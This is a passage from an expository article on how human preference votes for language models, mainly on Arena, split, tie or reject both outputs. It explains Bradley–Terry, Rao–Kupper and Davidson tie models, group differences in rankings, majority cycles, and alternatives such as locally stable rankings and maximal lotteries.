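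This is good evidence that careful people can split because their priorities differ, but not that they usually do. The 1,015 comparisons come from only seven people and 21 cases. Cao and colleagues chose the cases to make the differences between outputs easy to inspect, and picked a few qualities for each from a list of 87, so people probably agreed on the qualities more than they would for ordinary pairs. Agreement may also be lower for qualities that take work to check. When the LLM judges in the study chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time. For a medical question, a split vote could well mean that some voters noticed a mistake and others missed it.

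The distinction makes it possible to say where the gap and the variation come from. Write $x_k$ for how much more of quality $k$ output A has than output B, and suppose that everyone perceives this the same way. Voters differ in the weight they put on each quality, with average $\bar w_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. If their weights on different qualities are unrelated, then

$$g=\sum_k \bar w_k\,x_k,\qquad v^2=\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,x_k^2$$

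A quality that nearly everyone values equally adds to the gap between the two outputs but hardly to the variation among voters, while a quality that half the voters like and half dislike adds mostly to the variation.

Suppose voters give accuracy an average weight of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and length an average weight of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Output A is more accurate by 0.5. If A is also longer by 2, its average lead is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2.0, so it gets 60% of the votes. If A is longer by only 0.2, the standard deviation falls to 0.25 and A gets 98%. A's advantage in accuracy is the same in both cases, but the larger difference in length makes voters disagree more, which brings the vote closer to even.

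### Common wants and matters of taste

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) estimates such weights from Arena votes, using a method that economists developed to study demand for products such as cars. The data cover 128,850 battles in English from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. Caoui measured the length, formatting, readability and tone of each output, and used scores on standard tests to describe each model's abilities. The weight on each quality is an average that depends on the prompt, plus a deviation for each user.

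People disagreed mainly over style, meaning readability, length, tone and formatting. Zhang and colleagues found similar causes of disagreement by reading individual pairs, although the two studies used different voters and methods. On average, users liked a positive tone and disliked tentative answers.

The average weights also changed with the kind of prompt:

| Quality | Where users valued it | Where it counted against a model or output |
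|---|---|---|
| Model's score on knowledge tests | All prompts | – |
| Model's score on coding tests | Mathematics and coding | Writing, casual conversation and looking up information |
| Complex language | Mathematics and coding | Most requests for practical guidance |
| Bold text, tables and lists | Most of all when looking up information or seeking practical guidance | – |

Knowledge is the closest thing to a quality everyone wants. If one output reflects much better knowledge and the two are otherwise similar, a clear winner is likely whatever the subject. Coding scores have a negative weight outside technical subjects. Caoui suggests that developers may improve programming skill in ways that make the writing less fluent, so the negative weight doesn't mean that users object to the skill itself.

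A vote on a single prompt splits because individual voters' preferences differ from the average. Differences between kinds of prompt can change which output wins, but they don't split a vote by themselves. The wording of a prompt can also reduce disagreement among voters. As Caoui notes, a request for a concise Python script shows that the user doesn't want a long answer. Voters have more room to disagree about length when the user asks only for help with Python.

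It is harder to establish how much users who write the same kind of prompt differ, because Arena has so few repeated votes from the same person. Users contributed about two battles each on average in the 2024 data. In the 2025 data, Caoui could follow users only within a session, with about 1.2 battles each. The estimates of personal taste therefore rely heavily on the statistical model's assumptions, such as that differences between users follow a bell curve. The calculation also uses test scores that describe a language model as a whole, so it doesn't account for a factual mistake in one output. Caoui warns that Arena's technically minded users may notice finer differences than most people.

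Caoui also estimated how much of the gain to users between July 2024 and July 2025 came from more capable models and how much came from better style, meaning tone, readability and formatting. Capability accounted for 71% of the gain in coding and 68% in mathematics. In practical guidance, style accounted for 44% to 47%. This suggests that tastes have more influence when someone asks for advice than when they ask for code, though the figures don't measure vote splits directly.

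### Two versions of one model

If differences in style keep votes close, votes should be more one-sided between models that write alike. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They sorted pairs of models by how closely related they were and added a multiplier $k$ for each kind of pair to the Bradley–Terry formula:

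$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ beats }B)}{P(B\text{ beats }A)}=k\,(\xi_A-\xi_B)$$

Unrelated models have $k=1$. A higher $k$ means that votes are more one-sided than the two scores predict.

| | Multiplier $k$ | 95% interval | Share of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 44% |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 43% |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | – |
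| Unrelated models | 1 | – | 35% |

With a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

The gap-and-variation model explains this naturally. Two versions of one model usually have a similar tone, length and layout, so a voter who dislikes the style of one also dislikes the style of the other, and the two reactions cancel. What remains is often a difference that most voters value alike, such as fewer mistakes. In the earlier example, reducing the difference in length had the same effect. Bakshi and colleagues write the variation for a pair as

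$$v=\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scatter in how voters value each model and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scatter. If unrelated models have a correlation of zero, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 and a variation 27% smaller.

The higher share of ties also fits this explanation. When two outputs are nearly the same, many voters see no difference worth voting on, but those who do see one tend to agree about it. The multiplier therefore depends on how one counts ties. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, as on Arena, the multiplier falls to 1.19 for versions and 1.10 for sizes.

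The pattern holds for both code and other prompts, and when each model gets a separate score for every week. In a newer set of 135,634 votes, the multipliers were 1.24 for versions and 1.15 for sizes, but the sample was too small to establish either one separately. In that set, similar wording predicted one-sided votes better than similar meaning did, and knowing that two models were related added little to the prediction. Votes were more evenly split than the scores predicted when the outputs differed a lot in length, which would make sense if voters differ in the length they prefer.

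Models from different companies can also write nearly identical responses. *Artificial Hivemind* asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the outputs compared time to either a river or a weaver. A vote between two river metaphors leaves little room for differences in taste.

However, the multipliers describe win rates over many prompts, so they don't prove that voters agree more on any single prompt. Win rates between two unrelated models would also be closer to even if the models were good at different things. Related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, so one may win a larger share of them. Giving models separate scores for 20 topics didn't remove the effect, but prompts within a topic can still differ a lot.

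Bakshi and colleagues also tested the idea with three outputs at a time. In the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to three options, adding an output takes votes from the others in proportion to their popularity. If near-copies compete mainly with each other, however, adding a near-copy of A to a choice between A and B should take votes mostly from A. This vote-splitting can distort polls with three outputs.

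Arena shows only two outputs at a time, so the test of adding a third used four LLM judges and 200 Arena prompts. The odds of the judges choosing B over A were about 11% higher (95% interval 5% to 17%) when the third output came from a sibling of A than when it came from an unrelated model of similar strength. But within individual prompts the increase was only about 3%, and the interval included zero. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from siblings being strong on the same prompts. In an older collection of ratings from 1,396 people, the effect was clear for only one pair of versions, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

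The correction hardly matters for the leaderboard as a whole. It moved the average model by 2.2 points and no model by more than 8, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. It matters more to a developer checking whether a new version beats the old one. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions estimated the win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. Estimates based on the versions' results against other models remained about 2.5 points off, however many votes they used.

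## What does a tie or a "both are bad" vote mean?

A tie is one person's verdict, whereas an even split describes a group whose members may all have clear preferences. If ten tenants compare the two messages to the landlord and all vote for a tie, the company can send either one. If five choose the firm message and five the friendly one, half of them will get the message they like less. A ranking that counts each tie as half a win for both sides records five wins for each message in both cases.

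A tie can mean different things. One tenant may see no difference between the messages, and another may value the firmness of one as much as the warmth of the other. For questions with checkable answers, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) counts a tie whenever two models are both right or both wrong, so a tie doesn't show which happened.

Arena voters can choose "both are bad" when, in LMArena's words, both responses "aren't up to your standards". The data LMArena released in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* records these votes separately from ties. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a log of 1.8 million Arena battles from May 2023 to August 2024 in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. In that log, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so more than a third of votes were for neither response.

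### Dropping, halving or modelling ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for ties, so an evaluator has to drop them, split them or change the model. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) splits them when it fits Bradley–Terry scores, giving each language model half a win, and also fits a second statistical model that treats a tie as a third outcome.

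Dropping ties or counting them as half-wins can produce different rankings if some models tie more than others. Suppose model A wins 75% of its decisive votes but ties 40% of the time, while model D wins 70% of its decisive votes and ties 10% of the time, against the same opponents. A leads if ties are dropped, but if each tie counts as half a win, D leads by 68% to 65%. Half-wins pull the score of a model that often ties towards 50%, which is fair only if its ties show that it is no better than its opponents.

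The two classic tie models date from 1967 (Rao and Kupper) and 1970 (Davidson). Write $\pi_A=e^{\xi_A}$ for the strength of model A, where $\xi_A$ is its score. In the Rao–Kupper model, voters declare a tie when the difference they see is smaller than a threshold $\log\theta$:

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\theta\,\pi_B},\qquad P(B\text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_B}{\theta\,\pi_A+\pi_B}$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\theta=1$ there are no ties, and the formula is Bradley–Terry again. Davidson's model instead gives ties their own weight, which depends on both strengths:

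$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B+\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}{\pi_A+\pi_B+\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}$$

Suppose that in 100 votes against B, A wins 45, loses 15 and ties 40, and that B has the same record against C. The table shows how far ahead of B each method puts A, and what each method predicts for A against C.

| Treatment of ties | A's lead over B, in Elo points | Prediction for A against C |
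|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 191 | A wins 90% of decisive votes |
| Half a win each | 108 | A scores 77.5%, with ties as half-wins |
| Rao–Kupper ($\theta=2.63$) | 133 | 63.8% A, 7.6% C, 28.6% ties |
| Davidson ($\nu=1.54$) | 191 | 61.6% A, 6.8% C, 31.6% ties |

Although the leads differ a lot, the Rao–Kupper model predicts 78% and the Davidson model 77% when ties count as half-wins. A lead in points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator treated ties.

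Davidson's model gives the same lead as dropping the ties because, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains, its decisive votes still follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. In the Rao–Kupper model they don't, because voters who see only a small difference declare a tie, and the remaining voters, who see a large difference, favour the stronger model more heavily. If people vote this way, dropping ties exaggerates the gap. In the example, the decisive votes go 75–25 to A, but without the tie threshold the same voters would split 68–32.

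### What Arena's data gain from a tie model

Ameli and colleagues fitted both statistical models to 1,374,996 Arena comparisons among 129 language models. Ties made up 20.4% of these comparisons, so the researchers presumably left out the "both are bad" votes. When they used a single tie parameter for all pairs, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. A single parameter implies that pairs with the same score gap tie equally often, which is wrong at least for near-identical models, since they tie more often than unrelated ones.

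The researchers gave each language model a short list of numbers and calculated each pair's tie parameter by adding contributions from its two models. A separate parameter for each of the 3,455 pairs would fit the data too closely to be useful for predicting new votes. They then refitted the statistical models to 90% of the votes and predicted the other 10%. For the Rao–Kupper model, the table shows the error in the number of ties per pair as a percentage of the error with a single tie parameter.

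| Tie parameters | Error when fitted to all votes | Error on held-out votes |
|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 100% | 100% |
| 10 per model | 22% | 48% |
| 20 per model | 16% | 99% |

The version with 20 numbers per language model fits best but has almost no advantage on new votes. Ameli and colleagues report that their method reduces errors by two orders of magnitude, but they show this only for each model's overall tie rate in the votes used for fitting. Even the version with 10 numbers gained nothing on held-out votes when measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole distribution of wins, losses and ties. A Davidson model with one extra number per language model did better, lowering the held-out error in the counts by 30% and the divergence by 16%.

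The top of the ranking stayed stable under all the methods, while lower places moved more. Other analyses of Arena votes also found that ties matter more for prediction than for ranking. Bakshi and colleagues found that their correction for related models predicted new votes better mostly because it also modelled ties. Chen and colleagues calculated scores twice, once counting all ties and "both are bad" votes as half-wins and once leaving them out, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.999. So reversals like the earlier example with A and D are possible, but they can't be common on Arena.

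### Ties and easy prompts

Counting a tie as half a win for each model brings their scores closer together. In an Elo system with $k=32$, a model with 1600 points loses about 8 points when it ties with a model on 1400. This adjustment makes little sense if the prompt was so easy that both models would get it right, such as naming the capital of France. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that most ties are of this kind and reflect the prompt more than the models.

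The researchers used three sets of Arena battles: 106,000 among 55 text models, 24,000 among 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 among 17 models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. The researchers went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They predicted a draw when the two models' chances of winning differed by less than a margin tuned on the first 5% of the battles. In a second run, they still predicted every result, including draws, but didn't update the ratings after a draw.

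Skipping rating updates for draws improved predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The gains were small, with relative averages of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. On the search data, for example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no improvement, so the effect comes from the draws themselves. The ratings also did not become worse at predicting draws. At every margin Tang and colleagues tried, the ratings without draw updates gave a better combination of accuracy on draws and on decisive votes.

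To find out where draws come from, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective prompts. If 35% of votes are normally draws, about 48% would be draws on the easiest prompts. The draw rate on prompts rated above 0 for difficulty didn't differ clearly from the average, and the most subjective prompts produced fewer draws.

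Across all 106,000 text battles, by contrast, the difference between the two models' ratings was barely related to how often they drew. Draws were slightly rarer only in the tenth of battles with the largest differences, with risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws largely don't indicate equal ability. However, the standard tie models also predict a weak relationship. If equal models tie 36% of the time, Davidson's formula predicts ties 35% of the time for a gap of 100 points and 32% for a gap of 200, which is 0.90 times the rate for equal models. The 30 best text models on Arena in November 2026 were only 45 points apart, and over that range the predicted tie rate changes by about 0.2 percentage points. The flat relationship is therefore compatible with the standard tie models, and either way a single tie is almost no evidence of how close two language models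 are.

The link with easy prompts is less certain than the prediction results. GPT-4.1 alone rated the prompts' difficulty, with no human check, and visitors may not find the same prompts easy. Many easy prompts are also objective, such as simple sums, so the two risk ratios may partly reflect the same prompts. Tang and colleagues also seem to have counted "both are bad" votes as draws, since ordinary ties alone come to about 19% on Arena. If both models tend to succeed on easy prompts and fail on hard ones, combining the two kinds of vote would hide much of the effect of difficulty. They also updated all four systems one vote at a time, whereas Arena fits its scores to all votes at once, so the size of the gain may not carry over to Arena's ranking.

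Dropping ties is crude because it also discards the votes of people who compared two good answers closely and found them equal. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues at Berkeley instead trained a language model to read a prompt and estimate every model's score on it, along with a Rao–Kupper coefficient for how likely ties are. A tie on a prompt where everyone ties then has little effect on the scores.

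### When neither output is good enough

Because the level of the Bradley–Terry scale is arbitrary, the scores can't show whether the models are any good. Frick, Chen and colleagues used the "both are bad" votes to give the scores a fixed point. They added an imaginary bad model with a strength of 1, and set

$$P(\text{both are bad})=\frac{1}{1+\pi_A+\pi_B}$$

If A and B each have a strength of 2, the formula predicts that 20% of voters will reject both. If each has a strength of 4, it predicts 11%, although the models are equally matched in both cases. Under this formula, a high score means both that the model beats other models and that people seldom reject its outputs.

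This works only as long as voters keep the same standard. Chen and colleagues tested whether they do, using 1,260,967 votes by Arena visitors on 2,231 pairs of models that didn't change, such as dated versions of GPT-4 and models with published weights.

The researchers describe each voter with an acceptance threshold $r$. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the qualities that the voter perceives in the two outputs, then

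$$\text{the vote is “both are bad” if}\quad \max(q_A,q_B)<r$$

and otherwise the voter prefers the better output. Suppose a tenant would give the firm message 6 out of 10 and the friendly one 5. With a threshold of 4, the tenant votes for the firm message. With a threshold of 7, the same tenant rejects both, though the firm message is still the better of the two. (The rule doesn't cover ties. One could add them with a second threshold, as in the Rao–Kupper model, for how large a difference has to be before the voter cares.)

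For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and the share rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, while the share of ties stayed the same.

Voters' preferences between the two models changed much less than their use of "both are bad". From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% interval for its change over the whole period is −1.9 to +1.9 points, compared with a rise of about 14 points in "both are bad". The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in 2023, but only 8% of the votes date from that year.

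Harder prompts could produce the same pattern, since even an unchanged model fails more often on them. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, coding, mathematics and seven measures of difficulty, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. It was 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts without follow-up questions. However, the log doesn't include the prompts, so researchers can't use it to check how people judged the same prompt at different times. Another limitation is that a language model assigned the difficulty labels.

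A change in who votes can explain only part of the rise. Among 24,508 voters tracked for at least a month (each "voter" is an internet address, which several people may share), the share rose by 1.90 points a month for the same voter. It rose by 2.30 points when the same voter judged the same two models more than a month apart. Newcomers also started out stricter, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere.

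Chen and colleagues call this becoming pickier, whether voters demand more or notice more flaws in the same output. We can't separate these two changes using the votes alone. Meanwhile, the models on Arena improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end, so a steady share doesn't mean that the models haven't improved.

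The researchers also used the unchanged models to correct for the drift. For each of 18 models with many votes, they measured how the share of "both are bad" votes changed from month to month on pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted this change from the share on the model's own pairs. For example, if the share rises from 15% to 21% on a model's pairs and by 5 points on the other pairs, only the remaining 1 point could indicate a problem with the model. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and the number of models that appeared to be getting significantly worse from 17 to three.

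The correction removes any shift that all pairs share, so it works even if harder prompts caused part of the drift. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the uncorrected figure too, because a company needs to know whether its users are satisfied by today's standards. The log ends in August 2024, and the rise may have slowed or stopped since then.

The drift also affects rankings that count "both are bad" as half a win for each side. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two thirds of the decisive votes throughout, but decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of all votes as voters get stricter. With half-wins, its lead shrinks from 83 points to 66, although nobody's preference between the two models has changed. Without the undecided votes, the lead is 120 points both times.

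### What a forced choice conceals

In a forced choice, voters who see no difference and voters who would reject both outputs have to pick one anyway. The table shows three groups of 100 voters that would produce the same result, assuming that indifferent voters split evenly and those who would reject both outputs pick the less bad one.

| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Tie | Both are bad | Forced choice |
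|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters disagree | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60–40 |
| Most are indifferent | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 60–40 |
| Most reject both | 12 | 8 | 0 | 80 | 60–40 |

If the voters disagree, choosing A for everyone gives 40 people the output they like less. If most are indifferent, choosing A disappoints few people, and many of the 40 votes for B are guesses. If most reject both, the company shouldn't use either output, and the 60 votes for A only mean more people found it less bad than B. A developer who trains a model on these votes would reward A equally in all three cases.

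A forced choice can also show which output people lean towards when they would otherwise declare a tie. If the Rao–Kupper model is right, many of these people lean slightly one way. In the earlier example with 45 votes for A, 15 for B and 40 ties, the model predicts that 23 of the 40 voters who tied would choose A if they had to. An evaluator could test this by asking people who declare a tie to pick an output anyway.

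Chen and colleagues suggest asking voters for a forced choice on every comparison and asking separately whether the outputs are acceptable. This would identify the voters who reject both outputs and distinguish a choice between two good outputs from a choice in which only one is usable. It wouldn't identify the indifferent voters, who can find both messages to the landlord acceptable and still have to pick one. To identify those voters, the evaluator also has to ask them whether the difference matters to them.

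## What is lost when divided voters are merged into one ranking?

When a company gives all its users the top-ranked model, some of them get outputs they like less than another model's. If different people lose out on each prompt, everyone loses a little, but if it is the same people every time, the company serves one group of users well and another badly. A ranking can look identical in both cases, because it uses only the number of votes for and against each model.

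### Do the splits follow groups?

Arena has too little information about its voters to check whether the same kinds of people are repeatedly outvoted. Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, set up a study called HUMAINE to find out. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on 23,404 participants and 28 models. The study sampled 22 groups in the United States and the United Kingdom, each defined by an age range, ethnicity or political affiliation.

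Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each to two unnamed models at once. They then compared the models on five questions: which did the task better, communicated better, adapted better to the conversation, was more trustworthy and safe, and was better overall. For each question, they could pick a model or declare a tie, but there was no "both are bad" option.

Petrova and colleagues gave each model an overall score $\theta$ and adjusted it for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics:

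$$\text{score for this participant}=\theta+\frac{u_{\text{age}}+u_{\text{ethnicity}}+u_{\text{politics}}}{\sqrt{3}}$$

Their method keeps each adjustment $u$ close to zero unless the group's votes clearly differ from everyone else's. It also assumes that the adjustments add up, so that being young shifts a Democrat's preferences as much as a Republican's. For the main leaderboard, they weighted each group by its share of the census population, whereas on Arena a group counts in proportion to how often its members vote.

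Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and ranked first among them in both countries.

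Each group had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so chance alone doesn't readily explain why age shifted the ranks about twice as much as politics or ethnicity did. But each model had only 130 to 190 comparisons per group, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to one group's votes would have margins of error of 50 to 60 points. Many of the lower-ranked models were also statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in taste could move one of them several places. Prolific wrote in an earlier account, Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* (2025), that the group differences weren't large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

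How often participants declared a tie depended heavily on the question:

| Question | Ties |
|---|---|
| Overall winner | 10% |
| Communication style | 17–20%, depending on age |
| Task performance | 32% at ages 18–34, rising to 39% at 55 and over |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |

Participants nearly always had an overall favourite, although about a third saw no difference in how well the two models did the task. Style may have decided many of those votes, since people rarely called a tie on style. Most votes on trust were ties. The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations may have given no occasion to compare them, which is plausible because 72% were requests for information. In 1,000 comparisons, about 900 votes on the overall winner are decisive but only 350 on trust, so a ranking by trust needs far more participants to be equally precise.

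### Differences by language and by person

Arena's public data include the language of each prompt but not voters' ages. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26,172 votes on English prompts with 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese prompts. For each pair of models, it calculates the probability that two randomly drawn votes come from languages with opposite majorities. With only two sides, this probability can't exceed 50%, and it was 42% to 47% for the five most disputed pairs.

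In the most disputed pair, voters who wrote in English preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while voters who wrote in the other three languages preferred Gemini. The Chinese majority is based on only five votes, the Russian on ten and the Polish on 17. No language other than English had more than 30 votes in any of the five pairs. Khalaf and colleagues also had 253 pairs to choose from. If voters in all four languages were evenly divided between two models, the English majority would still differ from the other three in about one pair in eight. These examples are therefore weak evidence about any particular pair.

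When Polish and English voters really do rank models differently, they may still have the same tastes, with Polish voters marking a model down because it writes poor Polish. A company with Polish customers should care whether the cause is taste or poor Polish, but if it is poor Polish, only a better model would help.

Merging the languages also makes the result depend on the share of votes that comes from each language. Suppose that 60% of people writing in English prefer model A, but 30% of people writing in other languages do. If 70% of the votes come from English prompts, A wins with 51%. If half do, A loses with 45%, even though preferences within each group haven't changed.

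*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) computed a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users. The correlation between a user's Bradley–Terry ranking and the overall one averaged only 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With Elo ratings, it averaged 0.43. Such a large gap between the two methods suggests that much of the apparent disagreement comes from having few votes per person. A model that wins its only vote from a user gets an unlimited Bradley–Terry score but gains only a few Elo points. A fairer test would be to build a second ranking for each user from the same number of votes, drawn at random from everyone, and check whether the users' own rankings differ more from the overall one than these do.

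### Two populations with the same votes

Collecting more votes of the usual kind would not show whether the same people keep losing. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues demonstrate this in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) with six models and two populations. The table lists each population's preferences from best to worst.

| Population | Share of voters | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 60% | A B C D E F |
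| | 40% | F E D C B A |
| Mixed tastes | 10% each | A B C F D E |
| | | C B D F E A |
| | | C D A F B E |
| | | A E B F D C |
| | | B E D F A C |
| | | A D E F C B |
| | | A D E F B C |
| | | B C E F A D |
| | | B C E F D A |
| | | A C D F E B |

In the population with two camps, A beats B 60–40 because everyone in the larger camp prefers A and everyone in the smaller camp prefers B. Every other pair also splits 60–40 in favour of the model that comes first in the alphabet. In the population with mixed tastes, six of the ten groups (the first, third, fourth, sixth, seventh and tenth) prefer A to B, so A again wins 60–40. Each of the other 14 pairs also splits 60–40 in favour of the model that comes first in the alphabet.

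The two populations therefore produce the same votes on all 15 pairs, apart from chance. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the models the same scores in both cases and ranks them from A to F. No method that uses only the pairwise totals could tell the two populations apart.

The same ranking has very different consequences for the two populations. Suppose a user tries the top three models and keeps the best. With mixed tastes, every user finds their favourite, because it is always A, B or C. With two camps, 40% of users try the three models they like least. If a company offers only A, 20% of users get their last choice in the mixed population, compared with 40% in the two-camp population.

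Two votes from the same person are enough to distinguish two camps from mixed tastes. If voters form two camps, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D, whereas only half of them do if tastes are mixed. Checking this requires knowing which votes came from the same person, and the totals for each pair don't include that information. Caoui's figure of about two battles per Arena user suggests that the site's data could support this check for only a minority of voters, most of whom would have judged different pairs.

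### Majorities that run in a circle

In both of those populations, A at least beats every other model. Sometimes no model does, even though every voter has a clear order of preference. Suppose 90 people judge every pair among three models:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 30 | C | A | B |

In pairwise votes on three models, A beats B 60–30, B beats C 60–30, and C beats A 60–30. Whichever model a company chooses, two thirds of its users would prefer a particular one of the others. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, because each wins 90 of its 180 votes, and it predicts an even split for every pair. Three models that divided voters evenly would also get equal scores, so the scores can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

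The scores become misleading if a developer enters a copy of A. Suppose voters divide evenly between A and its copy and treat the copy like A in all other comparisons. Each model now appears in 270 votes. C wins 150 of them because it beats both versions of A, each version of A wins 135, and B wins 120 because it loses to both. The ranking puts C first and B last, and the scores predict that C beats B 58% of the time, even though voters' preferences haven't changed and B still beats C two to one.

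It is harder to say how common such circles are among real models. In 33,000 Arena votes on 20 models, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found mostly the same order as the site's Elo ratings, along with a circle among three models ranked 12th or lower. The circle could easily be chance, because each pair had only about 170 votes on average and three equally popular models form a circle one time in four. In the same data, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat all the other models it selected, although the models as a whole didn't fall into a clean order. GPT-4 was therefore the Condorcet winner, which is enough for someone who wants only the best model.

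*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looked for circular patterns in 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models. It cautions that pooling voters and prompts can itself create such patterns. For example, the pooled votes of the 90 voters above form a circle, although none of them prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A circle in pooled votes is therefore a sign of disagreement, and doesn't mean that the voters are confused.

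### Reserving places for a minority

Haghtalab and colleagues propose keeping a single ranking but choosing its order differently. They require it to be locally stable, a condition that comes from the theory of electing committees. For any number $k$, treat the top $k$ models as a committee. The ranking is locally stable if every model $a$ outside the top $k$ satisfies

$$P(\text{a user prefers } a \text{ to all of the top } k)\;\le\;\frac{1}{k}$$

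The condition entitles a third of the users to one of the top three places if they agree on what they want. The Bradley–Terry ranking violates this in the population with two camps, because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer F to all of A, B and C. Moving F up to second place puts everyone's favourite in the top two, and the condition then holds for every $k$.

To find such a ranking without knowing the camps in advance, their method collects several comparisons from each sampled user. It chooses one or more models that serve many users well, sets those users aside, and then chooses more models for the remaining users. In one version, the ranking lists models in the order they were chosen.

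They proved that their committees satisfy the condition approximately, with $1/k$ replaced by about $16/k$. This guarantees nothing for committees of up to 16 models, because no more than 100% of users can object. For complete rankings the factor is about 64, so the guarantee only starts to restrict the ranking below 64th place. The case for using the method in practice therefore depends on simulations.

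In the most relevant simulation, the team took the 20 highest-ranked models in a release of Arena votes and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They then simulated users whose preferences varied around one of these category rankings. When the variation was small, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation, it did so only for the top five, and with large variation it never did. The new methods satisfied local stability in every case.

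The simulation treats everyone who writes a certain kind of prompt as a camp. On Arena, the same person may ask for code in the morning and a poem in the evening, so the violations don't show that the site neglects a fixed group of people. The method also requires control over which models each user compares, and the number of comparisons per user grows with $k$. Arena's existing votes aren't enough, so it would have to persuade visitors to stay longer.

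A locally stable ranking is also easier to misread. With two camps, F ranks second even though it loses 60–40 to every other model. A reader who takes second place to mean "second best for most people" would be wrong, so such a list works better as a selection of models to try.

### A mix of models in place of a winner

Another approach gives up on ranking and assigns each model a probability. A maximal lottery is a mix of models that no single model beats on average. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times model $i$ beat model $j$, and $p_i$ is the probability of using model $i$, the mix has to satisfy

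$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij}\ge 0\quad\text{for every model } j,\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}-w_{ji}}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}}$$

If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100%. In the circle of A, B and C, each gets a third. Adding a copy of A only divides A's third between the two versions, and C gains nothing. This makes the method attractive for a site where developers enter many similar variants.

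Khalaf and colleagues found a different weakness, which they illustrate with two languages and three models, X, Y and Z. Among English speakers, X beats Y and Z, and Y beats Z. Among Spanish speakers, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Each majority is 80–20.

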